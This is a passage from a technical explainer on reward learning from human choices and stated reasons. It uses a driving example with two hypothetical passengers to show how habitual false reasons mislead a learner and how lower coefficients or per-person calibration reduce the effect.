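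A lower feature coefficient limits how far any one reason can move the belief. In the example with $\beta^c = 1.6$, reducing $\beta^f$ from 2.5 to 1 cuts the shift caused by a false reason from 7.4 to 2.2. That is less than the 3.6 from a correct choice, but Tom sometimes chooses wrongly, so $\beta^f$ has to be below about 0.9 for his choices to outweigh the false reasons in the long run. Truthful reasons lose the same amount of influence. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Basu and colleagues tested low coefficients against a consistent bias.

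When the choices give no evidence about the features in question, lowering the coefficient slows the damage from false reasons but doesn't stop it. A learner can do better by checking reasons against choices. After Tom says "speed", it could show him a pair with a larger conflict, such as three units of speed against three of clearance. At $\beta^c = 1.6$, choosing the drive with more clearance would shift the odds towards his weights by a factor of about 47, almost enough to cancel two false reasons. The learner could also set some comparisons aside and test whether the reward predicts them better when it is learned with the person's reasons than without them. If it doesn't, the learner should ignore the reasons.

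Per-person calibration builds this check into the learner's belief by including the possibility that a person names the same feature out of habit, whatever their weights are. Suppose this habit has a prior probability of 0.1, Nora's and Tom's weights are equally likely at the start, $\beta^c = 1.6$, and $\beta^f = 2.5$. Tom then chooses the drive with more clearance five times and says "speed" each time.

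| Pairs in the five questions | Belief in Tom if the learner assumes reasons are honest | Belief in Tom if it allows for a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and clearance conflict | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Drive A is better on both (Tom chooses A) | 0.00 | 0.20 |

When the features conflict, the learner can detect a habit of answering "speed", because any honest candidate in this example is unlikely to choose the slower drive five times and answer "speed" each time. Allowing for a habit then does almost no harm if the person is Nora. When the same drive is better on both features, allowing for a habit makes the learner less certain of Nora's weights and still doesn't let it identify Tom's.

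In practice, the learner would need a possible habit for every feature, and the candidates would have to include people who dislike a feature. It would also need enough comparisons to judge each person, even though the aim of asking for reasons is to save comparisons. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices per person and still describe the individual correlations as noisy. A car could start by assuming that a new passenger is as accurate as earlier passengers typically were, then adjust that estimate as the passenger answers, but nobody has yet tested this kind of calibration with importance queries and people's own preferences.
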